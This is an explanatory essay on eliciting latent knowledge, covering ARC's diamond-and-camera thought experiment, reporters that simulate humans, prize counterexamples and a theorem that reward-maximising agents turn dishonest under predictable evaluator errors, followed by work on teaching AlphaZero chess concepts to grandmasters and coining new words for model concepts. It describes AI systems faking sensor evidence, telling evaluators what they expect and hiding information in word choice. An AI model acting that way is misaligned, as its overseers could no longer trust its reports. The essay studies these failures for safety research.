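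The theft is also rare only while nothing is searching for it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that predicts what its cameras will show and then chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Suppose every plan it chooses leads to a picture of a diamond, and a fifth of these plans rely on a faked picture. C is then constant, so it gives no information about D, and the remaining uncertainty about D is 0.72 bits. The definitions of C and D haven't changed, but the search has selected the cases in which they differ. Consulting the scale as well would help, unless the search also finds plans that fake the scale's reading too.

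### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the problem of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the setup, one AI predicts or acts, and a second, called the reporter, answers questions about what the first one knows.

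A reporter can get every training question right in two ways. A direct translator finds the AI's latent for the diamond and reports its value. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the picture. If the camera is working, both give the same answer. If a thief has stolen the diamond and faked the picture, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

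In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It then looked for a counterexample to each kind of proposal.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes worlds that look identical on camera. But a human simulator could also vary its answers, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds that match what the camera shows.

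Under another proposal, training could penalise abrupt changes in answers. As the time a thief takes to raise a screen in front of the camera shrinks from 1 second to half a second, then a quarter, and so on, the screen eventually goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then changes abruptly, although the event has hardly changed. The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" is a small change to its internal state but a large change in the world it describes, so a direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

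A third group of proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with some task. The reporter could then hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on a real network. The center is looking for methods that work in the worst case, and several of its counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating directly, which may be false for many questions. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that a method would go much of the way towards safe deployment even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it.

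The reporter also has to find the right quantity to translate. *two challenges for elk* objects that an AI's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations. An AI that predicts people's reactions may represent both D and what a person watching the camera would think. A reporter might even take "the diamond is there" to mean C, and so honestly report C when asked about D.

### An impossibility theorem

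Friedl and colleagues define the problem formally and prove two theorems about it. In their framework, an agent is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. An evaluator rewards every answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess, like the human simulator above.

The first theorem is about evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the evaluator sees only the camera, and a faked picture deceives it in 2 per cent of training cases. If the AI can recognise the fakes, it earns the full reward by saying in those cases that the diamond is there, while an honest AI earns only 98 per cent. Every agent that earns the maximum reward is therefore dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator presses the wrong button at random 2 per cent of the time, honest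 answers earn 98 per cent and no other strategy does better.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then both earn the full reward in every training case, so a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce either one. The proof gives two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator, that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

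The impossibility result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training could still produce an honest agent. The result relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, but developers can't yet tell whether they favour the honest one. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, developers need some reason besides a perfect training score to expect an honest agent, and the prize proposals were attempts to supply one.

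The theorems otherwise make the developers' task easier by assuming that the AI and the developers have the same list of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Even then, the developers can't be sure of honest answers. Friedl and colleagues leave open what would count as an honest answer when a question is about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model, such as the imbalance of humours.

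Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the theorem, but there are several ways around its assumptions. For example, developers could stage thefts themselves, so that they know the right answers when the camera is wrong. This would remove the ambiguity only for the kinds of deception they thought of.

Developers could also use evidence from inside the network, because the theorem concerns only feedback on behaviour. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested whether a small model could identify what a more capable model had been trained to hide. The small model succeeded more often with information from interpretability tools than with the capable model's prompts and responses alone. The tools gave no benefit when applied to the capable model before that training, so the useful signal came from the hidden knowledge. The researchers could check the answer because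 they had planted the secret, but developers have no such check for facts that are latent for them.

A third approach tries to change how the model generalises. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality and indicates the quality each time. When using the model, developers ask for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This may make honest answers more likely, but the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model still has to extrapolate to one.

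### Teaching machine concepts to people

If the person has no latent that matches the AI's, the two have to communicate, which they can do through examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

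The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. For a given chess position, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. They looked for a direction along which the positions in the continuation it chose scored higher than those in a worse one, using as few of the network's internal quantities as possible.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, trained it on examples of the concept, and kept the concept only if this version improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because positions from grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

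Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would choose.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
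|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but because gains come in whole puzzles, this pattern of results implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The results still support a real improvement, though less strongly than the paper suggests.

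What the grandmasters learned is less clear. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the opposing king and later gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces, a trade players normally avoid. Studying such solutions might teach a specific concept, or it might only teach players to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, examples of a concept worked better than random positions, but they did not make this comparison with the grandmasters. Even a player who found every move might have been using a different latent that happened to lead to the same moves in these puzzles.

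### Coining new words

The concepts in the chess experiment had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts instead of borrowing familiar ones. Their example is a unit in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents sentiment as they understand it, whereas a new word would remind them to check. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and they reject the view that larger models alone will close it. They support this with examples rather than measurements.

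Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. For each word, they adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it, until requests containing the word produced responses like those in a set of examples. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples. The word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

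The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. To check each description, they put it in the request in place of the word and measured how much of the gap it closed. The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, but they were not always reliable. One word made the model use "like" as often as the examples did, but the model's description of that word closed only 32 per cent of the gap.

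Some of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. It suggested "lack" for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response length from 37 sentences to 4. The two models seem to share a meaning of "lack" that people don't, perhaps because Google trained both.

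This check works well for concepts like brevity, because anyone can count sentences. But if a word meant "the diamond is there", a description meaning "the camera shows a diamond" would also pass whenever the camera was accurate.
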